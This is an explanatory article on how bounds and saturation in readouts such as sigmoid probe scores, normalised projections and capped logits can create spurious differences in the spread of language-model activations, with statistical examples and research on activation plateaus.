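# Saturation and ceiling artefacts in comparisons of activation distributions

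## Activation distributions and the bounds on them

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. Researchers often collect activations under two conditions, such as two sets of prompts, and compare their averages and their spread, which is how widely the values vary within one condition. Many of the quantities they compare have a highest or lowest possible value, called a bound. If one condition lies close to a bound and the other does not, the first can show a narrower spread even though the underlying values vary just as much. A difference that comes from the bound alone is called a ceiling artefact. The same thing happens when an exam is too easy and both good and excellent students score at or near full marks.

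Suppose a researcher builds a detector that reads a language model's activations and scores the distress in a prompt from 0 to 1. The scores run from 0.3 to 0.7 on prompts that describe mild distress, and from 0.93 to 0.97 on prompts that describe severe distress. The first range is ten times as wide as the second, but the scores alone are not enough to show that the model represents severe cases more uniformly. The detector's last step squeezes every possible value into the interval from 0 to 1, and the severe prompts score near the top of that interval, so this step could have narrowed their range. To find out, the researcher has to trace the score back to the activations and check which steps limit the values they can produce.

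### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. The model's width is the number of entries in each vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them instead of replacing them. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) writes one such addition as h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), where h(l) is the vector before the addition and F is either attention, which brings in information from other tokens, or a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) specifies a location in it by layer and token position.

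A direction is a vector d of length 1 in the same space. The projection of an activation h onto it is the sum d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ, a single number that measures how far h extends along d. Such directions can track a concept well. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, constructed one for emotional valence from nine short stories, one per emotion. They ran 50 paraphrases of each story through the language model Qwen3-4B, averaged the activations for each emotion, and took the line along which the nine averages differed most. With no further training, the projection onto that line was higher for a positive film review than for a negative one about 83% of the time.

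A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. It takes the dot product of the activation h and a weight vector w, then adds a constant b, giving u = w·h + b. This is the projection of h onto the direction of w, scaled by the length of w and shifted by b. A sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), then turns u into a score. Inputs of 0, 2, 4 and 6 give scores of 0.5, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. In the distress example, u is the latent value, which is the value the readout would have had without the sigmoid. It is also the log-odds of the score, and on the log-odds scale the mild range is less than twice as wide as the severe one.

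McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained detectors of this general form on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Because these detectors had to judge whole conversations, they combined the tokens into one number before the sigmoid, for instance by taking the mean, the maximum or a learned weighted average. That choice affects the spread of the scores as well as their accuracy. A maximum over a long prompt uses only the highest-scoring token, which tends to push scores towards the ceiling. The scores were also imperfectly calibrated, in that a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right, so when McKenzie and colleagues wanted to pass uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute, they chose the cases nearest the median score and not those nearest 0.5. Similarly, a distress score of 0.95 is a position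 on the probe's own scale and does not directly measure how much distress the prompt contains.

Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of number. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and the feature's value is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activation, which is zero on most inputs and positive on some. Radwan and colleagues mention work at Anthropic that used this method to find features for emotion concepts and changed the model's behaviour by removing them. In the usual designs a feature's value cannot go below zero, so the values will show little spread in a condition where the feature rarely fires.

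Projections, probe scores and feature values are all readouts: quantities that a researcher computes from activations and then compares.

### Measuring spread

Suppose five mild scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and five severe ones are 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.02 for the mild scores and 0.0002 for the severe. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.14 for the mild scores and 0.014 for the severe. The same data therefore show a hundredfold difference if a paper reports the variance and a tenfold one if it reports the standard deviation. The interquartile range, which is the distance between the value that a quarter of the scores fall below and the value that three quarters fall below, is 0.2 for the mild scores and 0.02 for the severe.

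These measures respond differently to a bound. If an instrument records everything above 0.96 as 0.96, the standard deviation of the severe scores shrinks, but the interquartile range doesn't change, because both quartiles lie at or below the limit. Once more than a quarter of the scores are recorded at the limit, the upper quartile is also at the limit, and the interquartile range shrinks too.

Spread along one direction is also only a small part of the total spread of activations. In a model of width 4,096, the probe's score depends on one direction and is unaffected by differences along the 4,095 perpendicular to it. Severe prompts could therefore differ greatly in subject, tone or speaker and still get nearly the same distress score. To support a claim that the model represents severe cases "more uniformly" in general, a researcher would have to measure the whole vector, such as by summing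 the variances of all its entries or averaging the cosines between pairs of activations. Cosines are also bounded, since they must lie between −1 and 1.

### Where the bounds lie

| Readout | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU output | 0 | none |
| GELU output | about −0.17 | none |
| SiLU output | about −0.28 | none |
| Sigmoid score or softmax weight | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine between two vectors | −1 | 1 |
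| Attention logit in Gemma 2 | −50 | 50 |
| Output logit in Gemma 2 | −30 | 30 |
| 8-bit integer, before rescaling | −128 | 127 |
| Finite float16 number | −65,504 | 65,504 |
| Layer index, smallest Gemma 2 model | 0 | 25 |
| Projection after RMSNorm without gain, width 4,096 | −64 | 64 |
| Raw residual-stream projection | none fixed | none fixed |

The first three rows belong to the feed-forward networks, where each unit passes its input x through an activation function. ReLU returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU, as *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines it, is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SiLU is xσ(x). *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) expresses all three as the input multiplied by a gate that rises from 0 to 1. For large positive inputs, the gate is at or near 1 and the output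 is close to x, so it has no upper bound. For very negative inputs, the gates of GELU and SiLU approach 0 faster than x grows in magnitude, so the output approaches 0. Between these extremes, both functions dip slightly below 0. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) places GELU's minimum at an input of about −0.75, and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) places SiLU's at about −1.28.

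The bounds on an activation depend on where in the network a researcher reads it. The feed-forward layers of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, use a variant called GeGLU, which multiplies each GELU output by a second number computed from the same input. The GELU output cannot fall below −0.17, but the product can, because the second number can be negative or large.

Softmax turns a list of numbers, called logits, into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Transformers use it in attention to distribute weight among tokens, and at the output to give each candidate for the next token a probability. Because the weights sum to 1, one weight near its upper bound of 1 forces all the others close to 0. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) reports that Dehghani and colleagues saw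 training diverge when large attention logits produced nearly one-hot weights, with almost all the weight on one token.

Some models limit the logits before the softmax. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the rule as cap × tanh(logit/cap), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and sets the cap at 50 in the attention layers and 30 in the final one. Under the final cap, a raw logit of 10 becomes 9.6, one of 30 becomes 22.8 and one of 60 becomes 28.9. The slope of the curve at a raw logit of 30 is about 0.42, so a small difference between two logits near 30 shrinks to less than half its size. The cap also limits the log-odds, the difference between the logits of two answers, which Tanyel and Ayvaz use to measure a model's preference between them. The log-odds otherwise have no bound, but in Gemma 2 they must stay between −60 and 60 because each final logit stays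 between −30 and 30.

Computer arithmetic adds limits that network diagrams don't show. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open language model, warns that very large attention logits can overflow the number format, especially when training runs in low precision. In the 16-bit format float16, a result far enough beyond 65,504 becomes infinite, which people usually notice. But software that compresses activations to 8-bit integers commonly clips out-of-range values to the nearest end of the range without a warning. Rounding can have a similar effect close to 1. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so a sigmoid score above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. The format has only ten distinct values between 0.93 and 0.97 to represent the scores of all the severe prompts.

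A readout may also be a position, such as the layer at which a distress projection peaks for each prompt. The three Gemma 2 models have 26, 42 and 46 layers, so a layer index that starts at 0 has a maximum of 25, 41 or 45. If severe prompts peak in the last layer or two, their index can fall but has little or no room to rise.

### Normalisation and the figure of 64

Most current models normalise the vector that a layer reads before the layer computes anything. A common method is RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019). It divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n), and then multiplies it by a learned gain. The length of h is √(h₁² + … + hₙ²), which equals √n × RMS(h), so before the gain is applied, the normalised vector has length √n whatever h was. That length is 64 in a model of width 4,096,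 and 48 in the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has a width of 2,304.

The normalised vector has length 64, so its projection onto a direction d of length 1 cannot exceed 64, and reaches 64 only if the vector points along d. The projection is 64 times the cosine of the angle between the two, so this bound is equivalent to the cosine's bound of 1. Near the bound, the normalised projection grows more slowly as the raw projection increases. If the part of h perpendicular to d has length 10, raising the raw projection from 10 to 20 moves the normalised one from 45.3 to 57.2, and raising it from 20 to 40 adds only another 4.9. Most projections are far below the bound. The average squared projection over all directions is 1, so the projection onto a random direction is typically about 1 in size.

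Implementations add a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. This lowers the ceiling slightly because, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) note in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, it puts the vectors just inside the sphere instead of on it. The gain has a larger effect because it stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. For a projection onto a direction d taken after the gain, the ceiling becomes √n times the length of the vector with entries g₁d₁, …, gₙdₙ, where the g's are the gains. Two directions in the same layer can therefore have quite different ceilings, which a researcher can compute from an open model's published weights.

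No such formula limits a raw projection, one taken from the residual stream before normalisation. The stream is a sum, and successive layers can keep adding to it in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the stream as unbounded in models that normalise only the layers' inputs, and connect this with the massive activations that build up in such models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) likewise treats the growing length of the hidden vectors as something that normalisation must limit. A trained network with finite weights does have a largest possible projection, but its value depends on the weights, and there is no general reason to expect activations to cluster near it. A different architecture could restore a simple bound. Zhang and colleagues tested small GPT-style models in which each layer rotates the vector without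 changing its length, so a raw projection could never exceed that length.

If the distress probe reads the residual stream before normalisation, as the probes of McKenzie and colleagues do, the sigmoid is the only step between activation and score that imposes a fixed ceiling. Earlier bounds may still have affected what went into the stream. For example, a GELU unit deep in the network may have stayed near its lower bound for every mild prompt, and the probe's scores would not reveal this.

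### What "saturation" means

Hard censoring replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. ReLU does this to negative inputs. It maps both −0.1 and −10 to 0, which erases the difference between them. Clipping to 8-bit integers does the same at both ends of the integer range.

Soft saturation is a gradual flattening. A sigmoid never reaches 1 and preserves order, so in exact arithmetic a researcher can recover the latent value u from the score. In practice, a small error in the score becomes an error in u about 34 times as large at a score of 0.97, compared with 4 times at 0.5. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) correctly describes GELU and SiLU as saturating to 0 for very negative inputs, but 0 is not their lowest value. As the input decreases from 0, the output falls to a minimum and then rises back toward 0, so an output of −0.1 could come from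 either of two inputs.

Radwan and colleagues use "saturation" for something that happens in training. They worked with networks that classify emotions from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and added a training objective that pulled the networks' internal features towards a target such as the valence direction from the language model. They tried 25 versions. None improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it. They argue that the emotion labels had already aligned the features with the direction, so further supervision could only distort them. They distinguish this saturation from overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples.

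Accuracy had stopped improving, but the extra objective still raised the correlation between the features and the target direction by 0.01 to 0.36. The features could therefore still move closer to that direction, and the finding does not involve a bound on a readout. Radwan and colleagues also call the direction "essentially saturated" across separately trained networks, whose correlations with it lay between 0.60 and 0.77. These values are close to one another but well below 1, the maximum for a correlation, so their closeness does not indicate a ceiling.

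## The view that narrow spread near a bound comes from the measurement

On this view, a researcher who finds a narrow spread near a bound, as in the severe distress scores, should assume that the readout produced it until there is evidence otherwise. Researchers can often estimate in advance how much a bound will narrow the spread. The claim that the representation itself differs needs separate evidence.

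Most of the work behind this view comes from statistics, psychology and ecology. Within interpretability, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the related point that a raw probe score is hard to interpret without a stated floor and ceiling. But its ceiling is the best prediction that the full input would support, which is unrelated to spread.

### When the readout flattens

Let X be the latent value and Y = g(X) the readout. If X stays close to its mean μ, a straight line is a good approximation to g in that region:

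g(X) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(X − μ)

Here g′(μ) is the slope of g at the mean. The first term is a constant, so it does not affect the spread. The second term multiplies each value's distance from the mean by the slope, so the standard deviation of Y is roughly the size of the slope times the standard deviation of X. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method.

The slope of the sigmoid at u is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). It is 0.25 at u = 0, where the curve is steepest, and 0.045 at u = 3, where the score is 0.95. If two conditions have latent means of 0 and 3, and both have a latent standard deviation of 0.5, the rule gives scores with standard deviations of about 0.125 and 0.023. The first condition's scores have about 5.5 times the standard deviation of the second's and about 30 times the variance, although the latent spreads are identical.

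The rule is only approximate because the sigmoid bends within the range that X covers. If the latent values follow a normal distribution, a fuller calculation gives standard deviations of about 0.118 and 0.026, a ratio of 4.6. The artefact is a little smaller than the simple rule predicts, but a reader who saw only the scores would still think one condition was far more uniform than the other.

### When the readout cuts off

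Hard censoring has a similar effect, and its size has an exact formula for a normal distribution. Suppose the latent values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an instrument records every value above 0 as 0. The mean falls to −0.40. The average squared value falls from 1 to 0.5, because the upper half of the values are now zeros. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, or 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.58.

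The same calculation for other ceilings gives:

| Position of the ceiling | Share of values at the ceiling | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 above the latent mean | 2% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| 1 above the latent mean | 16% | −0.08 | 0.87 | 1.35 |
| At the latent mean | 50% | −0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 1 below the latent mean | 84% | −1.08 | 0.26 | 0 |

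A ceiling one standard deviation above the mean affects about one value in six. It lowers the mean by only 0.08 standard deviations, which someone checking the averages would probably not notice, but it reduces the standard deviation by 13%.

Discarding the values at the ceiling does not solve the problem. This is truncation, which removes the upper tail, whereas censoring records those values as equal to the ceiling. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a ceiling one standard deviation above the mean, censoring reduces the measured standard deviation to 0.87, and truncation reduces it further, to 0.79.

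Green, Shafto and colleagues (2015), in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, simulated this kind of artefact in a study of ageing. Psychologists have often reported that cognitive ability varies more among older people than among younger people. Green and colleagues suspected that some of the tests were too easy for the young. They generated scores for 2,400 imaginary people in eight age groups. The average score fell steadily from 30 in the youngest group to 19.5 in the oldest, and the standard deviation was 5.5 in every group. They then changed every score above 33 to 33.

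| | Youngest group, original | Youngest group, capped | Oldest group, original | Oldest group, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.84 | 28.96 | 19.59 | 19.56 |
| Median | 30.00 | 30.00 | 19.50 | 19.50 |
| Standard deviation | 5.31 | 4.13 | 5.52 | 5.44 |

The cap did not change the medians and lowered the youngest group's mean by less than one point. It reduced that group's standard deviation by 22%, close to the 23% expected from the formula for a censored normal variable, and hardly affected the oldest group. In the capped scores, people therefore appear to grow more varied with age, although Green and colleagues built the data without any such increase.

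A significance test did not reveal the error. Fligner's test, which checks whether several groups have equal variance without assuming a particular distribution, gave a p-value of 0.779 for the original scores and 0.001 for the capped ones. The capped scores did have unequal variances, but the cap caused the difference. A larger sample would only have made the p-value smaller. For the same reason, running more prompts cannot remove a suspected ceiling in probe scores.

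Researchers often treat scores at a ceiling or floor as true scores. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, cite a review of psychological and educational research by Liu and Wang, which found this practice in over 57% of the articles using t-tests and 70% of those using analysis of variance. Wang and Li point out that it biases the mean and leads to underestimates of the variance.

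### The largest spread that a mean permits

The two calculations so far depend on the shape of g or of the latent distribution. A more general result, the Bhatia–Davis inequality, needs only the bounds and the mean. If every value of Y lies between m and M, and the mean is μ, then

variance of Y ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m)

Since Y always lies between m and M, the product (M − Y)(Y − m) is never negative, so its average isn't either. Expanding that average and rearranging gives the inequality. The variance reaches its maximum only when every value equals m or M.

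On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance can be at most 0.25 when the mean is 0.5, and at most 0.0475 when the mean is 0.95. The corresponding limits on the standard deviation are 0.5 and about 0.22. When the mean is exactly 1, there is no spread. If the mean is unknown, the variance can be at most (M − m)²/4, the largest value of the right-hand side, which is 0.25 on this scale. This weaker result is Popoviciu's inequality.

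Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, worked out these limits for rating scales on which people choose a whole number, for example from 0 to 6. Their formula for the maximum is the Bhatia–Davis limit in different notation. On a 0-to-6 scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 3 if the mean is 3, and as high as 1.66 if the mean is 0.5, but it must be zero if the mean is 0 or 6. Whole-number answers also set a minimum. If the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation must be at least 0.5, because every possible answer is at least 0.5 from the mean. A plot of the permitted standard deviations against the mean is shaped like an umbrella.

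Fünderich and colleagues cite Taylor and colleagues, who studied large sets of ratings and concluded that the standard deviation is a poor way to compare how much raters agree on items with different averages. Items rated near the end of a scale can show more agreement simply because of where they are. The same problem weakens a claim that a model represents severe distress "more uniformly" because its scores are close together.

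The limits also affect standardised effects, which express the difference between two means in units of their pooled standard deviation. In an example from Fünderich and colleagues, two experiments both find a difference of 2 points on the 0-to-6 scale. In the first, both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standardised effect is 2/1.5 = 1.33. In the second, the treated group's mean is at the end of the scale, so its standard deviation must be 0. This lowers the pooled standard deviation to 1.06, and the same 2-point difference gives a standardised effect of 1.89.

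Fünderich and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from Many Labs, two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants read about a company executive who accepts that a policy will either harm or help the environment as a side effect, and rated how intentional the side effect was. The two versions of the story pushed the ratings towards opposite ends of the scale. Laboratories that found larger differences between the versions also had smaller standard deviations (correlation −0.78). As a result, the laboratories appeared to disagree more when their results were standardised. The variation between them, relative to the average effect, was 0.41 for standardised effects and 0.27 for raw differences. In another experiment, whose ratings lay near the middle of the scale, the two figures were 0.53 and 0.56. They chose their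 four datasets as illustrations, so these results aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

The same caution applies to a paper that reports the gap between two sets of probe scores in standard deviations, but the error may be in the opposite direction, because a sigmoid compresses the gap between the means as well as the spread. In the earlier example, with latent means of 0 and 3 and latent standard deviations of 0.5, the latent values differ by 6 standard deviations and the scores by about 5.2. In the rating-scale example, the raw gap stayed at 2 points and only the spread changed.

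### Findings that changed after a correction

Besides simulations and invented examples, the case for treating the artefact as the default draws on ecology, where the artefact may have misled a whole line of research. Ecologists expected places with more varied habitats to support more species, but some studies found that the number of species rose with variety and then fell. One explanation was that a more varied area leaves less room for each kind of habitat, and so for the species that depend on it.

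Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, argue that the fall came from the measures of variety. They reanalysed 285 observations from Catalonia that earlier researchers had used to support the theory. Those researchers had measured variety as the spread of land elevation. In the reanalysis, elevation cannot go below sea level, so its spread tends to be small where the average is low. The number of bird species also depends on average elevation, so an effect of the average could look like an effect of the spread. When Pellett and Valbuena used a measure of spread that does not depend on the average, the number of species rose steadily with variety. That measure assumes that the data roughly follow a beta, gamma or normal distribution, so their result depends partly on how well this assumption holds.

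They also tested the relationship between mean and spread on about 100,000 samples of land elevation and 40,000 samples of crop cover, which runs from 0% to 100%. In both, the variance changed with the mean's distance from the bounds as their formulas predicted. Using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, did not remove the dependence. Near an upper bound it makes the dependence stronger, because the standard deviation falls as the mean rises.

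Some researchers routinely correct for a bound. Guzhang, Jaeger and Poletti (2026), in *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention*, measured how well seven people could detect the orientation of faint striped patterns. Their measure of sensitivity cannot fall below 0, and its variance was smaller in conditions where its mean was lower. They took logarithms, which removed most of this relationship, before comparing the conditions, and did not report the relationship as a discovery about vision. Economists have met the same difficulty with health indicators. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* warns that measured inequality between countries may fall as the average nears a bound, simply because there is too little room for variation.

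None of these studies examined a neural network, but the slope rule and the inequalities still apply to a probe score because they do not depend on where the numbers came from. It is still unclear how often published differences in activation spread are artefacts of measuring near a bound.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that a bound could have produced a difference in spread, but not that it did. For example, besides their simulation, Green and colleagues had real scores from 2,680 people on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a dementia screening test with a maximum score of 30. The variance of the scores rose with age. In their abstract, Green and colleagues attribute the rise to a ceiling among younger people, but in the main text they describe a ceiling effect as likely. The real scores did not have the sharp spike at the maximum that the simulated ones had, which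 they explain by supposing that some people held back by the ceiling scored 28 or 29. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether older people's abilities are also more varied.

In the distress scores from the first section, the mild scores had ten times the standard deviation of the severe ones. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at the mild mean of 0.5 and 0.0475 at the severe mean of 0.95, so the sigmoid accounts for a factor of 5.3. The remaining factor of about 1.9 is a difference in the spread of the latent values. It needs another explanation, which may or may not lie in how the model represents distress. The Bhatia–Davis limit explains even less here. It permits a standard deviation of 0.22 for the severe scores, about 15 times the 0.014 observed, so the mean alone did not force the scores to be so close together.

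Differences in spread can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to bounds. In another of Green and colleagues' tests, immediate recall of a story, the variance differed between age groups (p = 0.004). When they compared age groups within each education level, they found no clear evidence of a difference, though smaller groups also make one harder to detect. A mixture of groups with different averages can have a wide spread even if the spread within each group is narrow. Mild prompts drawn from ten sources and severe prompts drawn from one could therefore differ in spread even if their scores were far from a bound.

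The argument does not apply far from any bound. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.24 at a score of 0.4, so the change in slope could produce a difference in spread of about 4% between two narrow sets of scores centred at those values, but not a twofold one. For a normalised projection with a ceiling of 64, the flattening at a projection of 5 reduces the slope by less than 1%. Raw projections from the residual stream have no fixed bound, so a critic would first have to show that something upstream had limited the values. If the condition nearer to a ceiling has the wider spread, flattening at that ceiling cannot be the cause of the difference and has probably hidden part of it.

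The argument also assumes that a more accurate value exists behind the recorded one. Wang and Li make this explicit in their definition of a ceiling effect, where a score at the maximum stands in for a higher true score that the test failed to record. They contrast this with measures on which the value at the limit is itself true. A person who drank no alcohol last week consumed exactly zero, and a better survey would not find a negative amount. It is less obvious which description fits a ReLU unit that outputs 0. A researcher can read the unit's negative input, but the unit passes only the 0 to the next layer.

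## The view that saturation belongs to the network's own computation

A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so later layers that read only its output cannot respond to differences among those inputs. On this view, the narrow spread of that output is a property of the network. When a network's nonlinearity compresses a signal and every later step uses the compressed version, it is the compressed values that affect the network's behaviour. A statistical correction that restored the original spread would describe a signal that the later steps never receive.

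### Network squashing and researcher squashing

The caps in Gemma 2 are a clear case of squashing by the network. Suppose the raw attention logits in two conditions have means of 0 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 2. With Gemma 2's cap of 50, the slope rule gives standard deviations of about 2 and 0.84 after capping. The softmax receives only the capped values. This compression happens on every run of the model, whether or not anyone measures it.

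The sigmoid in the distress probe is different because no layer of the model uses the probe's score. The model would produce the same text without the probe. The factor of 5.3 that the sigmoid contributed therefore does not come from the network's computation, although the remaining factor of 1.9 might.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a step that the network does perform. If two prompts give activations that point in the same direction but differ in length, RMSNorm makes the activations practically identical for the layer that reads them. Their raw projections would still differ, showing a spread that is absent from that layer's input.

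Even when saturation occurs in the network itself, later layers may be able to recover the original signal. A feed-forward unit's output is added to the residual stream, which still contains the vector the unit's input was computed from, so a later layer can often compute the same quantity again. If the saturation is soft, a later layer with large weights could also spread the compressed values back out. One saturated unit is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost a distinction. Stronger evidence would come from measuring how all the remaining layers together transform a small difference in an activation.

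### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region around an activation where changing the activation has little effect on the network's later computation. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They ran ten-token passages through the model and took the residual-stream vector of the last token after the first layer. They then rotated this vector towards random directions, keeping its length constant, and ran the rest of the model on the result.

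The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When the rotation started instead from artificial vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. The architecture alone cannot explain the plateau, because it was the same in both cases. But Heimersheim warned that the explanation might be trivial, since a model may behave oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

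Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided random directions by moving from one real activation to another. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one example, the two prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. They replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with each of 50 mixtures of the two activations, evenly spaced on the line between them, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the vector after the last layer hardly moved at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly moved again.

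For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final vector moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues divided each distance by its value at the end of the line, so a straight curve means the change was even, though it may have been small. They take the results as evidence that similar prompts share one stable region and dissimilar prompts occupy different ones. But the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

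They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. This supports the view that plateaus are part of what a network learns, because flattening caused only by the distance measure should have appeared in untrained models too.

### How layers build a plateau

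Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, note that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Janiak and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen2-1.5B, where the curve was smoother when they altered the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first. In GPT-2 Large, each successive layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary between them. Such small effects can accumulate quickly. If each of ten layers reduced a small difference by 10% relative to the length of the vector, only about 35% of it would remain.

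The feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, appear to produce most of the saturation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* from their own observations and earlier work. In GPT-2 Large, researchers moved an activation along a path from one prompt to another while holding the output of every attention layer at its average over the whole path. The plateaus changed little. When they froze the feed-forward outputs instead, the plateaus disappeared. They also found nearly the same plateaus in a version of the model without layer normalisation, although that version had been fine-tuned from a model that used it.

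Unlike a ceiling, a plateau surrounds the activation on all sides and has an edge beyond which the output changes quickly. Values need not collect at a maximum, so a histogram may look normal even where compression is strong. A plateau could therefore narrow the spread of raw residual-stream projections in a late layer, even though these projections have no fixed ceiling.

Finlayson and colleagues measured the compression more directly. They rotated an activation through a full circle and calculated how far the output of several layers moved per degree. In models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, the output moved slowly near natural activations and fastest at about 90° from them. When the circle passed through two natural activations, there was usually a barrier between them where the output moved fast. Pairs of artificial activations generally lacked this barrier. In every model, a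 randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair at least 93.8% of the time. The layers thus reduce small differences around each natural activation and enlarge the differences between natural activations.

These regions can also differ between conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia pages lay in three separate slow regions, and the English region was the largest. If two sets of prompts enter a layer with the same spread, but one lies in a flatter region, that set will leave with a narrower spread. Finlayson and colleagues measured how the model responds to rotation, but did not test this prediction by comparing the spread of natural prompts in the three languages.

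Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the regions affect behaviour. Adding a suitable vector to an activation from English text often makes the model continue in Chinese. The usual method adds the same amount every time, but they chose the amount for each activation so that it landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On 10,000 tokens of web text, this raised the share of Chinese next tokens from 74.8% to 77.9% and lowered the share that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the regions are not only a product of how the researchers measured distance.

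### Compression that depends on direction

One theory of plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature leaves small traces along the directions of many others. To suppress these traces while still responding to real features, a network would need a form of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether plateaus in six language models act as this kind of error correction.

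They constructed directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between pairs of prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated activations towards one concept, towards another and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold. They summarised the results with an exponent p. If only the overall size of a change matters, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity, p is 2. If the model responds more to single concepts than to mixtures, p is above 2. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be larger than a change along one direction by a factor of

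2^(1/2 − 1/p)

before it leaves the plateau, with size measured by the sine of the angle.

The median exponent p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 along concept directions and 2.02 along random directions. At p = 2.30, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a single concept. This effect is small, but p stayed above 2 in all six models. The measured directions may also be imperfect, which could lower p. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along those features and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

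If this is right, a projection onto a concept direction may lose less of its spread than the activation as a whole. Compression measured along random directions would then be a poor guide to the compression of a distress projection. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect some learned robustness other than error correction. That would change the explanation for the flattening, which would still happen inside the network.

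The evidence is less clear on how general plateaus are. Janiak and colleagues reported similar results in several other model families but named Gemma as a notable exception, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Their methods differed. Janiak and colleagues moved between two prompts, while the later experiments rotated a single activation.

### The fall in neural variability

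Neuroscientists have argued for longer about the same kind of narrowing. When an animal sees the same image many times, a neuron in its cortex fires a different number of spikes each time. Churchland, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Stimulus onset quenches neural variability*, analysed 14 datasets from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats. In every dataset, variability across repetitions fell after the stimulus appeared.

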